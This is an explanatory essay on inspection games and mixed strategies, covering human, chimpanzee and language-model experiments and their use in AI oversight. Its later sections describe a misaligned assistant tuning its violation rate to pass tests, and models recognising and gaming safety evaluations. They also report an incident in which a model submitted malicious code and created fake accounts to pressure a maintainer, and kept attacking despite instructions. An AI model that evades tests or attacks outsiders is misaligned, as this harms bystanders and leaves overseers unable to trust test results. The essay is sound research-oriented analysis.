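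The narrower claim seems right for these models, but it concerns only the share of error that is unpredictable, and total error can shrink at the same time. One reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein that led to the paper, was that incoherent systems will struggle to compete in the marketplace. Sohl-Dickstein later answered a similar point by saying that developers work to reduce total error but put no real pressure on what share of it is unpredictable. Both could be true, since commercial pressure might make AI agents much less noisy overall while leaving most of their remaining errors unpredictable.

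A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that a player using an optimal mixed strategy also counts as incoherent. In the worked inspection game, the agent violates at random on 5% of occasions. If each violation counts as an error, the agent's error-incoherence is 95%, the same as for a model that tries to comply but fails 5% of the time. An overseer therefore cannot use this measure to determine whether variation is strategic.

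### Circumstances the overseer cannot see

An agent can also look random while following a fixed rule, if the rule depends on something the overseer cannot observe. Harsanyi explained mixed strategies this way in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973), and game theorists call the idea purification. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* shows how it works by varying one payoff slightly in a way only one player can see, finding the point at which that player switches actions, and then shrinking the variation towards zero.

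Suppose the agent in the worked inspection game is a haulage firm that can skip a safety check. As before, it gains 2 from skipping if there is no inspection and loses 8 if there is one. Skipping also saves time, which is worth an extra t whether or not the inspector comes. Only the firm knows t, which depends on how late the lorry is running and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the probability of an inspection is p, skipping is worth 2(1 − p) − 8p + t on average, so the firm skips the check whenever t is above 10p − 2.

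The inspector's payoffs are unchanged, so it is still indifferent only when the violation rate is 5%. The firm must therefore skip the check when t is above 0.95, which happens when p is 29.5%. The firm never chooses at random, and on nearly every trip one choice is strictly better for it. But to an inspector who cannot see the delays, each trip appears to have a 5% chance of a violation.

If the time saved is never worth more than 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.095 and the audit probability falls to just under 21%. As the variation shrinks towards zero, the audit probability approaches the original 20%. The violation rate stays at 5% throughout. Harsanyi gave every player private variations of this kind, so that the inspector doesn't need to randomise either, and proved that almost all mixed equilibria can arise this way.

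Under purification, the firm no longer randomises, and its individual violations are unpredictable only because the inspector lacks information. Its violation rate is still strategic, though, because it depends on the inspector's incentives. If an inspection cost half as much, the cut-off would rise to 0.975 and the violation rate would halve, as in the original game. A firm that skipped the check whenever a lorry was more than an hour late, whatever the inspector did, would look just as random from day to day, but its violation rate wouldn't depend on the inspector's incentives.

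In both cases, an inspector who obtained the delivery schedule could predict every violation, but the schedule would be useless against an agent that really tosses a coin. For AI systems, the missing information may be as small as the wording of a request. Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing instructions without changing their meaning changed many models' success rates.

An agent's beliefs, like its circumstances, can be hidden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It always picks the one it believes will work better, and it has learned correctly how patients respond to each. It then meets patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, A succeeds for 20% of the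 new patients and B for 80%. In the other, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and nobody can tell from its past behaviour which model it has learned.

This AI is competent, follows a fixed rule and conceals nothing, yet an overseer could not learn what it will do from any amount of further observation of the original patients. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can at least rule out some of an agent's choices in a new setting. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the data. In the medical example, an overseer could test the AI on patients who take the second drug.

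### Telling strategy from accident

A strategic agent varies its behaviour because someone acts on forecasts of it. Its behaviour should therefore become less predictable when an overseer starts using forecasts against it. If variation has any downside for the agent, its behaviour should become more regular again when the overseer stops. Its behaviour should also change when the overseer's payoffs change. Random noise would not be expected to respond in these ways. A researcher could look for these signs by giving an agent the same task in several runs, ignoring forecasts of its behaviour in some and using them against it in others.

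A rise in variation is weak evidence of strategy, because opposition can make behaviour more variable for other reasons. Startled fish may swim erratically out of fright. An AI model that faces an opponent may reason for longer, and Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer. The comparison therefore needs a control condition in which the task is equally demanding but nobody uses a forecast of the agent's behaviour. Researchers could also compare runs with reasoning of similar length.

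Variation that doesn't fall when the overseer stops watching could still be strategic. Some insects fly erratically all the time, and an AI system trained against an opponent might likewise keep its irregular habits after the opponent has gone. To detect such a habit, a researcher would have to compare systems trained with and without an opponent. But if a system varies just as much in ordinary work, and nothing in its training rewarded irregularity, noise is the simpler explanation.

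Changing the overseer's payoffs is the sharpest test, because the theory predicts how much the agent's behavior should change. In the asymmetric smuggling game, the guard gets 1 for a miss at either site and 2 for a catch at site B. Raising the reward for a catch at site A from 2 to 8 should therefore reduce the smuggler's use of A from one night in two to one in eight. The researcher needs to measure the size of the change as well as its direction, because a noisy smuggler would not respond but a cautious one might abandon A completely. The test also requires that the agent know the overseer's payoffs or have time to learn from the overseer's responses. Detecting small changes in rare violations takes a lot of data. A researcher would need about 900 occasions in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 5% from one of 2.5% at the usual significance level.

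If an agent's rate follows the overseer's payoffs, the agent is responding to incentives, but it may not be randomising, since the haulage firm's rate would follow them too. Repeating a situation exactly can help to show whether it is. If the agent does the same thing every time, its apparent randomness came from circumstances the overseer didn't record. If its behaviour still varies, the variation comes from some source of chance, which might be deliberate randomising or only rounding differences on a busy server.

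## Whether people and language models can randomise as the theory requires

Randomising on purpose requires an agent to choose the right probabilities, which in equilibrium depend on the other side's payoffs, and to act on them without falling into a pattern. An agent can have either skill without the other. A smuggler who alternates between two equally good sites uses each at the right rate, but the guard can easily predict the next one. If the guard's payoffs call for site A only one night in eight, a smuggler who decides by tossing a fair coin avoids any pattern but uses site A too often.

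### People in inspection games

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested Tsebelis's claim about penalties on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to find out whether they had stolen. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and about half the participants faced the heavier penalty first.

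In equilibrium, raising the penalty from 6 to 25 should cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and leave the theft rate at 50%. The observed inspection rate fell by less, from below 83% to above 20%, and the theft rate also fell, from above 50% to below it.

The thieves responded sensibly to the inspectors they faced, although Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. With a penalty of 6, stealing pays on average whenever the chance of inspection is below 83%, which it was. With a penalty of 25, stealing loses money on average whenever the chance is above 20%, which it also was. The inspectors, by contrast, could have earned more by checking more often under the light penalty and less often under the heavy one. They behaved like the tax office that keeps auditing at its old rate after a penalty rises. They might have come closer to the prediction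 with more rounds. Each penalty lasted only 15, and *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports an experiment of the same size which found that people learn slowly in inspection games.

The theory also predicts that a bigger reward for inspectors will reduce crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections rose. At equilibrium, a player's incentives should change only what the opponent does, but in the experiment they also changed what the player did. Rauhut calls the first a strategic effect and the second an own-incentive effect.

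Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for violating with bonuses for complying. In their game, theory predicts that fines will reduce violations and bonuses will increase them. This can happen, for example, if the inspector keeps the fines and pays the bonuses. In the worked inspection game, a bonus of 1 would double the cost of visiting a complying agent, so the violation rate would have to rise from 5% to about 9.5% before inspection was worthwhile. Fines did deter violations in the experiment, but the prediction about bonuses looks much less reliable. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also studied employers who could reward or punish workers over repeated rounds. Rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could use them without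 inspecting.

### Whether people can avoid patterns

These experiments mostly show whether people choose each option at the right rate. Researchers have learned more about patterns in people's choices from Barry O'Neill's 1987 game. Each player holds a joker and three number cards and shows one card per round. One player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards; otherwise the other player wins. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, choosing independently of earlier rounds.

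O'Neill thought the results supported the theory of minimax play, which in games of this kind is the same as equilibrium play. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) re-examined the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found much less support. Players' choices were strongly serially correlated, meaning that they depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. Several players responded to their opponents' past moves, so they evidently thought those opponents had patterns worth following. Play did not move closer to minimax as people gained experience.

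Poor execution does not fully explain why people depart from minimax play. In *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis* (Shachat, 2002), people playing O'Neill's game could state their mixed strategies directly, but they still did not choose the minimax strategies.

Students in laboratory experiments have little time to practise the games they are given. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, compare these games to poker, whose rules take a few minutes to learn but which a beginner will play badly. They studied professional tennis instead, in which a server aims at the receiver's left or right and the receiver has to guess which side. Nobody can observe the payoffs directly, but if the receiver is guessing in the right proportions, the server should win equally often in both directions, which anyone can check from a videotape of the match.

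The theory predicts that a tennis player will win equally often when serving left and right. Walker and Wooders tested this in ten major matches, treating each server and each side of the court separately, which gave 40 cases. The two win rates differed significantly in only one case, when chance alone would be expected to produce two. The exception was Pete Sampras against Andre Agassi at the 1995 US Open. From one side of the court, Sampras won 61% of points when serving left and 85% when serving right. But the servers changed direction too often for their choices to be random, as people also tend to do when psychologists ask them to produce random sequences.

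Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test on nearly 500,000 serves. Men's win rates again fitted the theory closely. Women's fitted less well, except when the receiver was among the higher-ranked players. Both men's and women's serves were serially correlated, but those of higher-ranked men were less so. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men may have a stronger reason to avoid patterns, because their first serves are about twice as likely as women's to be aces, and a predictable server loses some of that advantage.

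Penalty kicks in football seem to come even closer to the theory. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players scored equally often whichever way they kicked and that their choices showed no serial correlation. This is the only one of these studies in which people passed both tests. A penalty taker may find it easier to avoid alternating than a tennis player who serves every half minute. But the evidence is thinner, with 1,417 kicks, and Gauriot and colleagues point out that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so the kicks are not really repetitions of one game.

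Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute even the finding about win rates. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, and let a serve's chances depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves. They find that most elite players win more often with some serves than with others. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and Anderson and colleagues calculate that a best response would have won 91.5%. They don't recommend it, because it is a pure strategy that Djokovic would eventually learn. They attribute the lost points mainly to servers' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

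The same analysis weakens the evidence from serial correlation. If receivers return a serve better when it lands where the last one did, a server has a good reason to switch direction, and even equilibrium play will contain a pattern. So too much switching does not by itself prove that a player is failing to randomise. But muscle memory probably doesn't explain all of it, because people also switch too often in laboratories. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, a study of more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays, found the same tendency in the people who call the plays. It also reports that pitchers throw too many fastballs and football teams pass too rarely, and estimates that correcting such errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

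Any skill professional footballers have at randomising may not carry over from the pitch to other settings. Gauriot and colleagues recount that one research team reported that professionals also played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory games, but another could not reproduce this.

### Chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played matching pennies on touch screens. Each animal pressed left or right. The matcher won food if the two choices agreed, and the mismatcher won if they differed. The matcher's payoffs differed across three versions of the game, while the mismatcher's stayed the same. As in the smuggling game, only the player whose payoffs stay the same should change its behaviour.

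The mismatchers should have pressed right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three games, and they did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. The matchers stayed near 50% throughout, as they should. In the third game, an inspection game, the chimpanzees' rates were on average 2 percentage points from equilibrium, while those of two groups of people were about 13 points away. According to Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, there were six chimpanzees and 16 Japanese students. The other human group came from Bossou, in Guinea. The chimpanzees played many more rounds than the people, but they were still closer to equilibrium when the researchers compared only the first 400 rounds.

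None of the players knew their opponents' payoffs at the start, so the chimpanzees could not have worked out the equilibrium. They reached it by reacting to what their opponents did. Martin and colleagues found that chimpanzees responded to recent moves more strongly than people did, and that a statistical model could predict the chimpanzees' choices much better than people's.

These chimpanzees played each move at close to the equilibrium rate, but someone who kept a record of the game could have predicted their moves better than a person's. This is awkward for Miller's theory that primates evolved to be unpredictable. The measure doesn't test for patterns alone, because the model also had information about which role the animal was playing. The researchers also left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which the animals strongly favoured one side of the screen. Still, the result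 shows how a group can match an equilibrium on average without any member choosing at random. Each animal adjusts to the other's latest habits, and these adjustments average out.

### Language models choose one action

A language model draws each word from a set of probabilities, so it might seem well suited to mixing. Foster tested six models in the asymmetric smuggling game, where k is the guard's reward for a catch at site A. Three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and three were models Foster could run on local machines (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). None is its developer's most capable model. The models made each decision in a new conversation, against an unnamed participant they would not face again. The prompt listed both sides' payoffs and did not mention randomising.

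The guard should watch A half the time however large k is. With k at 8, the six models watched A in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned before answering. People did so 96% of the time in the Goeree and Holt (2001) experiment that Foster adapted. This is an extreme form of Rauhut's own-incentive effect.

In the smuggler's role, a model should use A 25% of the time when k is 4 and 12.5% when k is 8. Most of the models used A less when k rose from 2 to 4 but hardly changed when it rose to 8. GPT-6 Luna moved in the right direction but not far enough, using A 33.6% of the time when k was 4 and 23.1% when k was 8. Nemotron stayed at about 47% because it nearly always chose whichever site the prompt listed first.

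Always watching A may be reasonable in a single encounter. It does better than watching B whenever the smuggler uses A more than one night in eight, and Luna, for one, used A much more often than that. But when many copies of a model are at work, they all make the same choice, so an opponent who has met one copy can exploit the rest, even though each copy acts only once.

The models failed to randomise even when they had worked out the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of the replies, and all 28 from Gemma and Qwen derived the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. One reply noted that in equilibrium the model would be tossing a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Smugglers often picked B because the equilibrium gave B more weight. If every copy reasons this way, smugglers who should choose B 88% of the time always choose it, and the guard can predict their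 choice.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had found the same gap a year earlier. The models it tested worked out the right strategy for asymmetric matching pennies but failed to carry it out. In a nearly identical game with a different story, the models were less likely to consider equilibrium. They tried instead to guess what the opponent would expect them to do, and their choices became chaotic.

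When k was 2, the other five models in Foster's tests, like Gemma, split evenly as guards because of the order of the options. They chose the first-listed action almost every time, and each of the three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

Foster also tried raising the temperature, which adds noise to the models' choices. The choices became more varied, but they drifted towards 50:50, which is right for the guard but wrong for the smuggler when k is 4 or 8.

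### When the probabilities are given

To test whether the models could carry out a mix without having to choose it themselves, Foster removed the opponent and the payoffs. Foster told the models to pick one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and another letter otherwise.

No model could reliably choose between two letters with the stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Claude Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the likelier letter (3,840 replies each for Gemma and Qwen). GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, where exact mixing would have produced about 166. Reasoning made the models less accurate. Qwen's average error across the nine stated probabilities rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered at once to 18.4 when it reasoned first. People tend instead to match probabilities, choosing the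 likelier option about as often as it is likely, even when always choosing it would earn more.

In another version, each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier ones. With even odds, the overall shares improved for five of the six models, but only because those five switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences. An opponent who knew Gemma's habit could predict the tenth choice with certainty from the first nine. Tennis players also switch too often, but far less often than these models.

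West and Potts found similar habits in the Llama 3.1 models and traced them to the training done after the base model. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's larger instruction-trained model answered 7 most of the time, while the base model spread its answers much more evenly. In lists of ten numbers, the further-trained models avoided repeats, as people do. In rock-paper-scissors against the same kind of opponent as in hide-and-seek, the larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. Meta's instruction-trained version won 17% and lost 67%, and was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

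The base model was still some way from equilibrium, at which it would have won and lost equally often. These models are old, but Foster's much newer ones show the same narrowing. West and Potts's explanation, that most of this training rewards a model for converging on a correct answer, is plausible for both. Converging is a disadvantage in a game that has no correct answer.

### What a random-number tool repairs

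Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model could call it up to four times and use the numbers in any way. The table lists the models in order of how well they played the game with the tool and gives each model's average error in percentage points. Even exact mixing would have shown errors of about 1 to 3 points, because the samples were limited.

| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Share of game decisions using the tool when k was 4 or 8 | Game, with tool |
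|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly all | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (k = 8 only) | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

All six models could use the tool to carry out a mix chosen for them. Gemma did this most accurately but played the game worst. It drew a number in 98% of its game decisions when k was 2 and its own payoffs gave it no reason to prefer either site, but it hardly ever used the tool when they favoured one site. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time but still chose badly in the smuggler's role, so it must have been drawing with the wrong probabilities.

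Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain from this by using half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best response and the other half to measure how well that response did. Against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, the opponent earned between 4% and 14% more than at equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. These two fairly ordinary commercial models can therefore already play this game about as well as the theory requires, if they have a source of random numbers. The game is simple, though, and all the payoffs are in the prompt.

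### How poker programs learned to mix

Other kinds of program learned to play mixed strategies years before these tests. Poker players need such strategies because opponents soon learn to call a player who always bluffs with a weak hand and to fold against one who never bluffs. In 2017 Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. In 2019 their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker.

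These programs learned by playing against copies of themselves, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each round, the program calculates how much better each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to a running total. It then plays the actions with the largest positive totals more often. In matching pennies, a program that loses by showing heads shifts towards tails, its copy responds, and the two keep adjusting to each other, rather as the chimpanzees did. But in two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies the program has used approaches an equilibrium. In the standard version of the method, the program plays this average after training. It stores a probability for each action, and a random-number generator picks the move.

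Poker programs thus get their probabilities from training and their randomness from somewhere else. Training language models against each other won't necessarily teach them the right probabilities. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a pair of models in which a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to check the answers. The game closely resembles the inspection game and has only a mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is generally not stable under training, so two models that keep adjusting to each other need not settle there. It may not even be reachable by adjusting the models' weights.

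They responded by changing the rewards during training to keep the pair near a point where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to check. With a small Qwen model on programming problems, this cut confidently wrong answers by up to 52%. This is a sensible solution for a developer who controls both sides, and it avoids mixing altogether. A developer who wanted a model that mixes well would need something more like the poker programs' average, but ordinary training keeps only the latest version of a model.

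### What training and tools would have to supply

To find the right probabilities, an agent needs to know the other side's payoffs or have enough experience to do without them. The chimpanzees had enough experience, as did the tennis players, who had played for years. Foster's models were given the payoffs but mostly used their own. Practice against opponents who exploit mistakes might correct this, but any skill gained is worth testing in games not used for practice, because footballers' record in the laboratory is uncertain. The guarantee behind the poker method doesn't automatically apply to inspection games, because they are not zero-sum.

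Acting on the probabilities is the easier part. Foster recommends that users who know the right mix tell it to the model and supply the random numbers. Users could also let the model set only the probabilities and have ordinary software draw the action and carry it out. The model could not then ignore the draw, as Gemma in effect did.

Such an arrangement also determines who can predict the agent. If a company's pricing agent draws on the company's own random number generator, a rival cannot foresee the agent's next move, but the company can record every draw and reproduce the move, as Alice could if Bob gave her the seed.

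Without a random number generator, the models in these tests were poor at being deliberately unpredictable. Much of the variation in their choices depended on the payoffs, the order of the options or the letters used to label them, all of which an overseer with the prompt can see.

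## What a clean test record shows when the agent may choose how often to fail

Suppose a company wants to release an AI coding assistant but fears that it may be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and might write insecure code on purpose. The company sets it 1,000 test tasks and will release it only if it finds no violations. Customers will then use the assistant 10,000 times. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use this example to work out how far a clean record should reassure the company.

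The naive calculation treats the violation rate as a fixed trait. Suppose the company thinks the odds of misalignment are even, and that a misaligned assistant would violate on 1% of tasks. The chance that such an assistant passes all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, while an aligned one always passes. A clean record therefore lowers the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000.

But a misaligned assistant that gains only from violations after release has a reason to violate less often than 1% of the time.

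### An agent that sets its own rate

Assume that the tests look exactly like real tasks and that the assistant remembers nothing from one task to the next. It then has to use the same violation rate, p, in tests and in real use. It gains 1 from each violation after release and nothing from anything else. With N tests, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^N, so its expected gain per later use is

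p(1 − p)^N

Raising p slightly has two effects. The assistant gains (1 − p)^N from violating more often, and it loses Np(1 − p)^(N−1) because the company is less likely to release it. These are equal when 1 − p = Np, which gives

p = 1/(N + 1)

With 1,000 tests, a misaligned assistant's best violation rate is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance of passing, after which it violates about 10 times in 10,000 uses. The tests therefore catch about 63% of misaligned assistants and make the rest violate less often, since without the tests they would have violated on all 10,000 uses.

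A clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27% here, so it is much weaker evidence than in the naive calculation. More tests would hardly make the company surer which kind of assistant it had. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would cut its violation rate to 1 in 10,001 and still pass 37% of the time, though the company could then expect about one violation from it instead of ten. The expected number depends on the ratio of uses to tests, so a million tests before a billion uses would still leave about a thousand violations.

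The 37% depends heavily on assuming that the assistant gains nothing from complying. If each compliant use is worth u times as much to it as a violation, its best violation rate is 1 − N/((N + 1)(1 − u)), or zero if that is negative. With 1,000 tests, the assistant does best never to violate if it values a compliant use even a thousandth as much as a violation. In this model, the financial agent described earlier, which stole a quarter of the time when it faced a single trial, would never steal if it faced two. But if the assistant loses a hundredth of a violation's value with each compliant use, it gains from release only if it violates more than about 1% of the time, and at that rate it almost never passes 1,000 tests.

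The assistant can keep to such a low rate without choosing at random. Foster's models could not carry out even a 1% mix without a random-number tool. But the same calculation applies to an agent, like the haulage firm's, whose choices depend on details that vary from task to task, if the tests and the real tasks come from the same pool.

The company's rule can reject an aligned assistant for honest mistakes. One that accidentally writes insecure code once in 1,001 tasks will also fail the tests 63% of the time. If the company forgives a few failures to avoid rejecting it, a misaligned assistant can violate more often at the same risk of rejection. Counting failures won't distinguish the two assistants, so the company has to examine what went wrong in each failure.

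### When the agent can tell tests from use

An agent can adapt to tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to remove the fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. Volkswagen's engineers produced the same effect on purpose, with software that detected an emissions test and switched the car to a cleaner mode. If an agent can always recognise a test, the overseer can learn nothing from a clean record about how it will behave in use.

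Kovařík and colleagues also analyse an agent that can only sometimes tell whether it is being tested. Most tasks give it no clue, but occasionally it sees something that could occur only in a test, or only in real use. It complies in the first case but not in the second. Its best choice on tasks without a clue depends on which kind of clue is more common.

If tests often contain clues that they are tests and real tasks don't, a task without a clue is probably real, so the agent may do best to violate. Some tests will also lack clues, so running more tests makes the overseer more likely to catch the agent. If instead real tasks often contain clues that they are real, a task without one is probably a test. The agent then does best to comply until it is certain a task is real, and it will pass any number of tests.

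Certainty that a use is real can have this effect even when it is rare. Suppose that the agent can never be sure it is being tested, and that it gains nothing from complying. With 1,000 tests, it does best to violate only when certain that a use is real, if it expects to be certain on more than 1 in 1,001 real uses. If it is certain on 1% of them, it will violate 100 times after release without having failed a test, and further tests would not expose it.

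| Misaligned agent | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Violations in 10,000 uses | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | below 0.005% |
| Sets its own rate, never knows where it is | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Certain of being in use on 1% of uses | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Always knows where it is | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The company may also fail to recognise a violation when it sees one. Kovařík and colleagues give the agent a third option, a harm that the tester can't distinguish from compliance and that is worth less to the agent than an open violation. A misaligned agent then never truly complies. By the formula above, if the hidden harm is worth more than about a thousandth of an open violation, the agent does best by causing only hidden harm. The tests would then prevent all open violations but no hidden harm. Kovařík and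 colleagues warn against concluding from the simplest model that enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned system as small as the tester likes.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can check a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, for signs that it recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training that was meant only to make it more capable and included no alignment tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, but it never mentioned this on capability tests. The model had therefore become better at spotting alignment tests, rather than simply calling everything a test.

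This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. In a test where models could falsify logs, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether o3 now behaved well for good reasons or had stopped writing this reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

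Anthropic also has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states review each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the model's test results.

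Other developers' models also recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from having almost no awareness of tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Some models can also identify which test they are taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers.

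### The replay of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated.

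*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested how common such behaviour is by running eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model had a permitted target and notes on its earlier failed attempts, and the researchers checked whether it attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

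These figures may mean that Anthropic had largely fixed the problem, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise a test of alignment, which would reduce the number of attacks too. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the reduction to better alignment.

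A model may also have a clean record because it is unable to carry out an attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it explained why it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles and less often said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish awareness of an alignment test from awareness of a simulation because the two can bias results in opposite directions. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it expects to hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still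 advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, and the case of Mythos 5 supports that advice, since it called its targets simulated when they were real.

They also replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. Before Mythos 5 resumed work, they edited its notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The more evidence they added, the more likely Mythos 5 was to say, when asked separately about the maintainer, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence in its notes. After they added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

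An overseer who tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would therefore have forecast far too few violations, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To separate better alignment from better recognition of tests, researchers need to change what a model believes about its situation without changing anything else about it. Anthropic came close with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it suppressed some internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that recognising tests had been preventing some misbehaviour, although suppressing a feature may change more than one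 belief.

Researchers can also tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to a task built to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one sentence in one task.

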